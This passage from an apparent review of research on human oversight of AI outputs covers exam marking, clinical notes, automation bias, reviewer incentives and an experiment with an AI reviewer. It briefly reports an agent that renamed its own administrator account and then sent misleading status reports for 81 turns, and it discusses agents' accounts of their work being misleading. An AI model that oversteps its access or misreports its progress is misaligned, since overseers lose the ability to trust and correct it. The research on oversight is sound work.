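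General-purpose AI, by contrast, can summarise the evidence or write the assessment, which is analysis the officer would otherwise have done. To find an error, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the AI was not needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full productivity gain and meaningful oversight.

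Relins and Birks argue that a force cannot avoid this by reserving the full check for important cases, because nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to act on a safeguarding concern.

The coursework appeal fits their argument well, but "incoherent" is too strong as a general conclusion. That conclusion would follow only if every useful check took about as much work as the original task. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only two in five silent defects, but even that poor detection rate was useful, and they didn't have to write the whole program themselves to achieve it.

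### Sources and explanations

Checking can also take much less time than producing when the reviewer can trace each claim to its source. Finding one email in a 200-page file might take an hour, but confirming that it is on page nine takes a minute. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer of such notes can compare the text with what someone said. A claim that a suspect poses a low risk is harder to check because no single sentence supports it.

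How much source links help depends on how people use them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

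Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. A reviewer gets no such warning when the explanation for a wrong answer is consistent. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident in their final answers.

In this experiment, "explanation" meant supporting details for an answer, not an account of how the AI reached it. According to research that Relins and Birks cite, even a model's step-by-step reasoning often does not reflect what determined its output. Similarly, a comment that justifies a mark of 6 may not give the reason the AI chose 6.

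Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The evidence therefore supports links only when people open and read them. Kim and colleagues also cite an evaluation that found AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements.

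Source links also do little to reveal omissions. Even if every sentence in the appeal summary linked to the correct page, the panel member would still not see the email. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can have support for everything in it and still leave out a decision or condition that the reader needs. Similarly, when an AI marker comments that an answer "does not mention the Treaty of Versailles", no single line can confirm this, so the reviewer has to read the whole answer.

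Software can help by pointing the reviewer to what is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that learned from old summaries which sentences in a medical record clinicians tend to include. It then lists any such sentences missing from an AI summary. In a test on 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The tool took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary. The test shows that a cheap tool can find real omissions, but it did not measure how many the tool misses or how much time it saves a reviewer. A school would need a record of good summaries to train such a tool.

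Simply asking a second AI whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and measured how often they scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the reviewers did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which is close to redoing the summary. Even then, the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 37% of the notes that had them, and it also flagged 6% of the notes that had none.

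*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when AI models checked answer keys, a task closer to exam marking. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added to a key, but only 10% and 15% of the valid answers that researchers had removed. A larger model restored 38% of the missing answers, but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct key. If a key omits a valid answer, a student who gives that answer may lose marks, and the AI's mark will still match the key.

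### Errors carried into later steps

Errors are harder to catch when an AI agent works in several steps, because each step can depend on an earlier one. For example, an agent might transcribe a handwritten exam answer, list the points the student made, award a mark and write a comment. If it misses the word "not" in the transcription, the list, the mark and the comment may all be based on that mistake. A reviewer who compares the comment with the transcription would then find that they match, and would have to check the handwriting to discover that both are wrong.

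*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically occurred early and its symptoms appeared much later. It also describes an agent that was logged into a chat system as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The agent then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never restored the account's name or completed its task. Someone who read only those status reports would have seen an ordinary delay.

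*Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which follows false claims as they pass between AI agents, notes that later agents may correct or soften a claim as well as repeat or amplify it. But the reviewer can't count on a correction, and finding the original mistake may mean going back through dozens of steps. *PIVOT* (2026) calls manual inspection of long records unscalable. It also reports that the most common failure in its analysis was that the agent ignored information it had, so a log showing that the agent opened the right document does not prove that it used the contents.

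Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to oversee agents while the agents work, and that current products make this very difficult. There are many steps to follow, and the agent's own account of them may be misleading. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* shows how code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

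Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But a reviewer still needs the attention and knowledge to use them, and the researchers believe that prolonged use of AI weakens both. They cite studies of lost skills, including one of doctors who perform colonoscopies, and developers' own reports of disengagement. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and much of this evidence comes from using AI in general, not from reviewing agents. The evidence supports concern about long-term effects better than it supports the paper's broad claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

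Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so if tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, later versions may produce more of them. Errors would then become harder to see while the approval rate went up. They present this as a possibility and do not measure it.

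## Over-reliance on a system that is usually right

A system that is usually right gives its reviewer a good reason to check it less. Psychologists first studied the consequences in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work pilots used to do by hand. Later experiments with office tasks and with doctors showed that people also ignore good advice from machines, sometimes in the same hour that they accept bad advice.

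### Two experiments in a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

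For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with changing reliability caught roughly four fifths.

Average reliability can't explain this gap, because it was the same for the two constant groups combined as for the participants whose system kept changing in reliability. The malfunctions weren't hard to see either, since participants caught nearly all of them when they had only the gauges to watch, whether or not reliability varied. They missed failures when a steady system had given them no reason to look and other work needed their attention. A teacher who checks AI marks between lessons is in a similar position,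 but has no gauge to show when a mark is wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had some students fly a simulated flight with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the same instruments without help. The students with the computer knew that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

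The aid failed in two ways. On some events it gave no alert, and participants who relied on it made an error of omission by not responding. Participants with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for those without it. On other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and participants made an error of commission by following it about two thirds of the time. Skitka and colleagues later found fewer errors of both kinds among participants who expected to answer for their accuracy.

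These percentages describe only the moments when the aid failed, so they don't show that people do worse with an aid overall. Suppose an aid misses 6 events in 100 and its users respond to all the others. If they catch 59% of those 6, they miss about 2.5 events in total, while people who catch 97% of 100 events unaided miss 3. In this example, people miss slightly fewer events with the aid than without it, so the case against the aid depends on the wrong advice it gives.

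A teacher who accepts a wrong mark from marking software makes an error of commission, and one who misses a wrong mark because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. On their account, a reliable and consistent system inclines people to check less, some more strongly than others. Whether they actually check less depends on the situation, especially on how much other work competes for their attention. A person whose attention is elsewhere may miss a fault or follow advice without comparing it with the evidence.

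When a person skips checking the system's output, nothing bad happens most of the time, because the system is usually right. The person comes to believe that skipping the check is safe and does it more often. Noticing a failure can interrupt this cycle, but hidden errors let it continue.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. They also discuss participants who looked at the readings that contradicted wrong advice but apparently didn't take them in, and followed the advice anyway.

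In later experiments, some participants disregarded contradictory readings and followed the aid. Inattention explains this less well, since a person who notices a contradiction and still defers to the machine is trusting it too much. The difference matters to an organisation that monitors its reviewers. It can tell from a log that a teacher never opened a student's answer, but not whether a teacher who did open it failed to take it in or thought the mark looked wrong and assumed that the AI knew better.

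### How much checking would be right?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that missed failures do not prove that anyone checked too little. A person can look at only one thing at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. The more reliable a source is, the less often it should be checked, and a source that never fails need not be checked at all. To call someone complacent, researchers must first work out how often that person should have checked and then show that they checked less often. Moray later called a person who checks too often "sceptical" and one who checks at the best rate "eutactic".

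The objection is easy to apply to marking. Let *c* be the time a check takes and *L* the harm from a wrong mark, measured as the amount of a reviewer's time worth spending to prevent it. If false alarms cost nothing, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

In the 600-answer example, where 5% of marks are wrong and checkers detect 60% of the errors, a one-minute check of each answer is worthwhile if preventing a wrong mark is worth more than 33 minutes of checking. If only 1% of marks were wrong and the detection rate stayed the same, preventing a wrong mark would have to be worth nearly three hours. A teacher who approves the marks on a weekly quiz without checking them may be using time well, but doing the same for a university entrance exam would be hard to defend.

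Checking also helps the reviewer estimate how often the AI is wrong, so some checking can be worthwhile even when no single check is worthwhile on its own. Whether to check also depends on who sets *L*, since a student may set it much higher for a wrong mark than the reviewer would.

Neither cockpit experiment fully meets Moray and Inagaki's standard. Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed malfunctions without working out how often participants should have looked at the gauges. Skitka and colleagues have a somewhat stronger case, because their participants could have checked instruments they knew were always right. But those participants also had other tasks, and the experiment did not establish how much time they should have taken from those tasks to check the instruments.

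Parasuraman and Manzey accepted the need for a standard. They proposed that complacency requires someone monitoring a system, monitoring that falls below some standard, and a visible effect on performance. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) comes closer to meeting this test. Its 24 participants supervised a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings participants opened. Participants checked too little to verify the diagnoses, and following a wrong diagnosis was associated with especially incomplete checking.

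But that experiment judged people against a standard of complete verification, while Moray and Inagaki asked for a standard of optimal checking. Someone who skips a few readings to save time might be acting sensibly. The evidence that people check incompletely is therefore stronger than the evidence that they check less than is rational.

An organisation that has promised a full check should be judged by whether it checks everything. If its managers believe that checking one mark in ten is the best use of staff time, they can argue for that openly, but the argument doesn't justify claiming that a person has checked every mark.

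### Checking values that an AI has extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to ordinary office work. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

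The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants who rejected a value had to type in the right one, while others only had to reject it. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

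Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a meaningful difference. The result for the first three values is evidence against the idea that a good first impression makes people careless, at least over ten items. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so larger rewards might still make a difference.

When participants had to type a correction, they rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that they applied a stricter criterion for rejecting a value. Accuracy was 68% when they had to type the right value and 66% when they didn't, and this small difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. A marking system creates the same incentive if a teacher can accept a mark with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, and the errors missed there affect students.

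Participants corrected 82% of slips such as two swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong row or column, but caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Recognizing that one value was correct required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones, so the errors did not generally make them slow down.

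Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop* calls attitudes "the strongest predictor of performance", ahead of demographic factors. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

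This does not show that sceptics make better reviewers in general. Nobody assigned attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. More importantly, four of the seven values were wrong, so a person inclined to reject would often be right.

Suppose a reviewer who is sceptical of AI catches 75% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 35% of its correct values, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25%. If four in seven values are wrong, the sceptic judges 71% of values correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic judges 66% correctly and the enthusiast 74%. These rates are invented, but they show how the sceptic can be more accurate when the AI is often wrong and less accurate when it is usually right. The sceptic still catches more errors, which may matter more than overall accuracy if missed errors cause serious harm.

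### Radiologists who use AI too little

Many people rely on machines less than they should. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on aircraft warning systems, describes a similar "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore a system's advice. If software flags suspicious exam marks, a teacher who has dismissed ten false flags may well dismiss the eleventh without reading the answer.

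The most detailed evidence of under-use comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patient records. Each time, the radiologists saw either an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Some assessed the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember the earlier estimate.

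The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The AI was not given the clinical histories, so a radiologist could add information it lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that optimally combining the AI's estimate with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of participants.

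The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's estimates, although their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical histories did improve their assessments by 4%. Payments for accuracy made no significant difference, and the AI slowed the radiologists down slightly.

The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing the AI's estimate improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened them when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but made assessments worse among those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. More information should not worsen the judgment of someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment.

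Their model is a modified version of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's estimate points to the condition. A radiologist who combines the sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, provided the likelihood ratio reflects only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own knowledge. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own judgement close to its full weight.

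The radiologists made a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the AI's estimate partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's estimate as entirely separate evidence.

An invented example shows what happens when someone makes both mistakes. A radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate should multiply the odds by 8. In one case, the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, so all its evidence is new. In another, its estimate is based mostly on a shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist had already considered, so the new evidence should multiply the odds by only 1.2.

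| | AI's evidence is all new | AI mostly repeats what the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's estimate without AI | 20% | 20% |
| Correct estimate with AI | 67% | 23% |
| Estimate under the best-fitting model | 34% | 34% |

The radiologist adjusts their estimate by the same amount in both cases, which is far too little in one and too much in the other. People can even adjust in the wrong direction. When the AI's predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, though on average they should have lowered them.

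A teacher could make the same mistake when marking an essay. Suppose the teacher thinks it is weak mainly because it is short, and then sees that the AI has given it a low mark. If the AI also marked it down for its length, a teacher who treats that mark as a second opinion is counting the same evidence twice.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. This advice assumes that radiologists will keep combining the evidence badly. If they could learn to do it well, the researchers say, assisted radiologists should get many more cases. The model also describes an overall tendency, and about 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. The AI in the study was an image classifier that gave probabilities, and people might give more weight to a language model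 that argues for its answer.

The radiologists could compare the AI's reading with their own, and people who have done the work themselves may cling to their own conclusion. A reviewer who accepts a mark without opening the answer has only the AI's judgement to go on. This difference may partly explain why the radiology experiment found too little reliance on the AI and the cockpit experiments found too much.

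### Human and AI against the better of the two

The radiologists' failure to gain from AI is not unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

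Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. In tasks where they created something, such as text, the average effect was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

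A reviewer added to correct an AI that is already more accurate than they are has to be selective. For example, if an AI marks better than a teacher does alone, the teacher has to change its marks only where there is good reason to think they are wrong.

Still, "the better of the two" is a demanding comparison, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will be more accurate, and the answer may differ from one kind of case to another. The experiments varied widely in their tasks and results, and those in the analysis had appeared by mid-2023, so most tested older systems. Many measured how people make decisions with advice, which isn't quite the same as checking a finished output. Average accuracy also doesn't measure the severity of errors, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it but prevents a few disastrous mistakes could still be worth having.

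### What an override rate conceals

Organisations that want to know whether their reviewers depend too much on AI often have the override rate available, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. It equals *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Organisations cannot safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or distrust from a high one.

Three hypothetical reviewers each check the 600 AI marks from the earlier example, 30 of which are wrong. Each reviewer changes 30 marks, an override rate of 5%. In this example, changing a wrong mark always corrects it, and changing a right mark always makes it wrong.

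| Reviewer | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Wrong marks left in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Chloe | 2 | 28 | 56 |

Ana's review is perfect. Ben leaves as many wrong marks as he found, and Chloe, who does little better than someone choosing which marks to change at random, nearly doubles the number. Their manager sees the same override rate for all three, and it matches the AI's error rate, which might look reassuring.

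Ben both over-relies and under-relies on the AI. He accepts 15 marks that he should have changed and changes 15 that he should have accepted. Perhaps he trusts the AI on long essays, where it is weak and checking is tiring, and overrules it on short answers, where it is strong and he has firm opinions. If so, urging him to trust the AI less might improve his marking of the essays but worsen his marking of the short answers.

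Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 2% over a year, the AI may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have learned to leave correct marks alone. As with the detection rate, the organisation can tell these explanations apart only if it knows, for at least a sample, which marks were correct.

Even with that knowledge, we can't tell how much the AI influenced anyone. A teacher who accepts the AI's incorrect mark of 6 might have given the same answer a 6 without help. To measure the influence, we need the mark the teacher gave before seeing the AI's, or marks from comparable teachers who never saw it. The radiology experiment could detect both kinds of mistake because it included assessments made with and without the AI.

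## When someone else bears the cost of a missed error

A student can lose a university place because of a wrong exam mark, while the teacher who let it through loses almost nothing. The earlier test for whether a check is worthwhile, *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*, combined all the harm into one quantity, *L*. Separating the teacher's share of the harm from the student's shows that a teacher can have good reason to skip a check the student would want.

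Suppose a teacher can either glance at an AI's mark or check it carefully. Careful checking costs the teacher *c* in time and effort, and raises the detection rate by *d*. A missed error costs the teacher *L*, perhaps through an awkward conversation with a parent, and costs third parties *E*. The teacher gains from checking carefully when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

but the teacher and the third parties together gain when

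*p* × *d* × (*L* + *E*) > *c*.

Suppose 5% of marks are wrong, and a careful check raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. The check takes a minute, which costs £0.50 at £30 an hour. A missed error costs the teacher £5 and the student £200. On these invented figures, the teacher's expected gain from a check is 0.05 × 0.5 × £5 = £0.125, a quarter of its cost. Including the student's gain, the total is £5.125, more than ten times the cost. The check is worth doing, but a teacher who considers only their own costs won't do it. Over 600 answers, careful checking would take £300 of the teacher's time and catch 15 more errors, saving students £3,000.

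This teacher would check carefully only if more than 20% of the marks were wrong, but a careful check is worth doing whenever more than about 0.5% are. An improvement that brings the AI's error rate below 20% can therefore leave students worse off. Suppose a glance catches 20% of errors and a careful check catches 70%. At an error rate of 21%, the teacher checks carefully and about 38 of the 600 answers keep a wrong mark. At 19%, the teacher only glances and 91 answers keep a wrong mark. The error rate would have to fall below 8% for students to end up with fewer wrong marks than at 21%.

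### Fines and bonuses

A school could make the teacher bear more of the cost by auditing a share *a* of the marks and fining the teacher *F* for each missed error it finds. If we ignore *L*, careful checking is worthwhile for the teacher when *F* exceeds *c*/(*p* × *d* × *a*). If the school audits one mark in ten, the fine must be more than £200. If the AI improves until only 1% of its marks are wrong, that threshold rises to £1,000, because the teacher must check five times as many marks to find each error.

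A careful teacher would rarely pay such a fine. If careful checking catches 70% of errors, expected fines are £0.30 an answer at either error rate, and the school could add that amount to the teacher's wages. But few schools could fine a teacher £1,000 over one exam answer.

Alternatively, the school could pay the teacher a bonus for each audited mark that turns out to be right. The bonus has to be as large as the fine would have been, because the teacher is motivated by the difference between getting the money and not getting it. But the school would pay it on nearly every audited answer, because nearly every mark is right whether or not anyone checked it.

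| Error rate | Total gain from a careful check | Fine or bonus needed per audited answer | Average bonus paid across all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £5.13 | £200 | about £20 |
| 2% | £2.05 | £500 | about £50 |
| 1% | £1.03 | £1,000 | about £100 |

At an error rate of 1%, the check is still worth about twice what it costs the teacher, but the school would have to pay about £100 per answer to get it done.

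Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a theorem about a reviewer who corrects AI outputs. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses a level of effort *e*, which costs *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and raises the chance of catching an error by less. The reviewer knows *p*, never makes a correct output wrong, and cares only about pay and effort. The employer sees whether outputs are correct but not how hard the reviewer worked, and pay can't fall below zero.

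If the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct output, the reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earned:

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where *q*′ and *c*′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. The bonus needed for a given level of effort is therefore *c*′(*e*)/*q*′(*e*) divided by *p*. The theorem covers any payment that depends linearly on which outputs are correct, including one based on random spot checks. To keep effort above a fixed minimum, expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where the constant *C* depends on that minimum. Each time the AI's error rate halves, this lower limit doubles.

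A second theorem covers more complicated schemes, such as a prize for a batch with no errors. The required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but for a reviewer who values every pound equally, the proven minimum grows only in proportion to log(1/*p*). As the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, log(1/*p*) rises by about half while 1/*p* rises fivefold, so a well-designed prize might cost much less than a bonus for each correct mark. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by paying reviewers for catching planted errors, whose number doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

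Pay has to rise so steeply in the theorem because the theorem rules out fines, which the exam example allows. The theorem also has no third party. Its employer wants the errors caught and finds this expensive, whereas a school that bears little of the harm may not want to pay for the check at all. If each wrong mark costs the school £10, a careful check saves it £0.25 on average, half of what the teacher's minute costs.

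Making the organisation liable for harm to outsiders would give it a reason to pay for oversight. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from a theoretical model that holding the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to share liability between the AI's user and its manufacturer, who chooses how accurate to make it.

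According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organisations facing the contracting paradox may delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already found in a theoretical model that an employer who wants a person to put in effort is likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

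### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested whether less reliable AI keeps people engaged. His paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model in which a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and either follows it or makes the effort to investigate and learn the truth. Suppose a wrong decision is ten times as bad as having to make that effort. If the signal has a 20% chance of being wrong, the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. If a better AI's signal about the same candidate has an 8% chance of being wrong, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 8% of the time.

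In this model, decisions are perfectly accurate when the AI is perfect and also when it is useless, because the recruiter then always investigates. They are less accurate in between. The result for a useless AI assumes that effort always reveals the truth, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic model would not start from perfect accuracy. A recruiter who accepts the 8% risk is acting sensibly, since investigating would take more effort than it is worth to them. But a good candidate whom the recruiter wrongly rejects gains nothing from the saved effort.

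Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and had each judge 44 job applications only on the candidate's mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he could compare each decision with a test score. One group worked without AI. The other groups received recommendations that were correct about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told each group how accurate its AI was. Recruiters earned their hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They received feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the 32 he used for the main results.

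Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and opened more sections of it than those with the 85% AI. They were also more accurate on average, an advantage that came mostly from the more experienced recruiters. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not when he counted only correct decisions.

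The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* overstates these results by calling them "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The two AI groups differ by one percentage point. He also notes that the stronger AI would have scored about 85% without a recruiter.

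Given that comparison, "asleep at the wheel" describes the recruiters poorly. They would have done about ten points better by copying every recommendation from the stronger AI. To end up at 74.4%, they must have overruled it on more than one application in ten and been wrong more often than right when they did. They may have overruled it carelessly, after a quick look at the application, but the averages don't show whether they did.

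Collins also points out that the instructions differed in tone as well as in stated accuracy. For example, Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and the other that its AI had performed "well", so the wording could have produced the effect. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

The results on effort are also the ones relevant to the checking model, and other research supports them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. But Dell'Acqua varied only the AI's reliability. All his recruiters could earn the same bonus, and he did not vary how much a wrong decision would harm a candidate. His experiment therefore tests how people respond to *p*, but not how they respond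 to *E*.

### How long to check

Reviewers can also choose how long to spend on a check. Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking as a search in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error caught now takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs *D* minutes later. A reviewer who minimises the total should not check at all when the error rate is below

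*p*† = κ/(*D* − *R*),

and should otherwise check for κ × ln(*p*/*p*†) minutes.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer should spend about nine minutes on each output.

Lijo draws four predictions from the model:

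- Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, as long as checking remains worthwhile. In the example, that is about 11.5 minutes.
- While checking is worthwhile, better AI makes the work faster but does not reduce the share of outputs that go out wrong.
- Outputs that are easier to verify reduce both missed errors and total time.
- A reviewer who trusts the AI too much works faster and lets more errors through.

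The second prediction follows from when the reviewer stops. The reviewer keeps checking until the risk of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, when another minute is no longer worthwhile. With a worse AI, reaching that point takes longer, but the remaining risk is the same. In the example, a third party would therefore see no benefit from a better AI until its error rate fell below 0.85%. This exact result depends on the search formula. With other plausible detection curves, the share of missed errors changes as the AI improves.

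Lijo's ideal reviewer counts all ten hours lost to a missed error, even though, as the paper notes, someone else often loses them. A reviewer who counted only 30 minutes would have a threshold of 25%. At an error rate of 5%, this reviewer would not check at all, and 5% of outputs would go out with errors instead of 0.85%.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it is. If the true error rate is high enough that this reviewer still does some checking, the mistake saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per task but adds more than 33 minutes to the total once the extra missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from a model of workers who divide limited time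 among projects. In their model, better AI improves the combined result if workers judge it accurately, but can worsen the result over some range if they overrate it.

Lijo used an AI reviewer to test the predictions about checking time and excessive trust. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, checked briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup used three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

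When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, so the gradual rise the formula predicts appeared only in the average. In another part of the experiment, the instructions gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through.

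Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it checked too little. A further instruction to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but did not look anything up.

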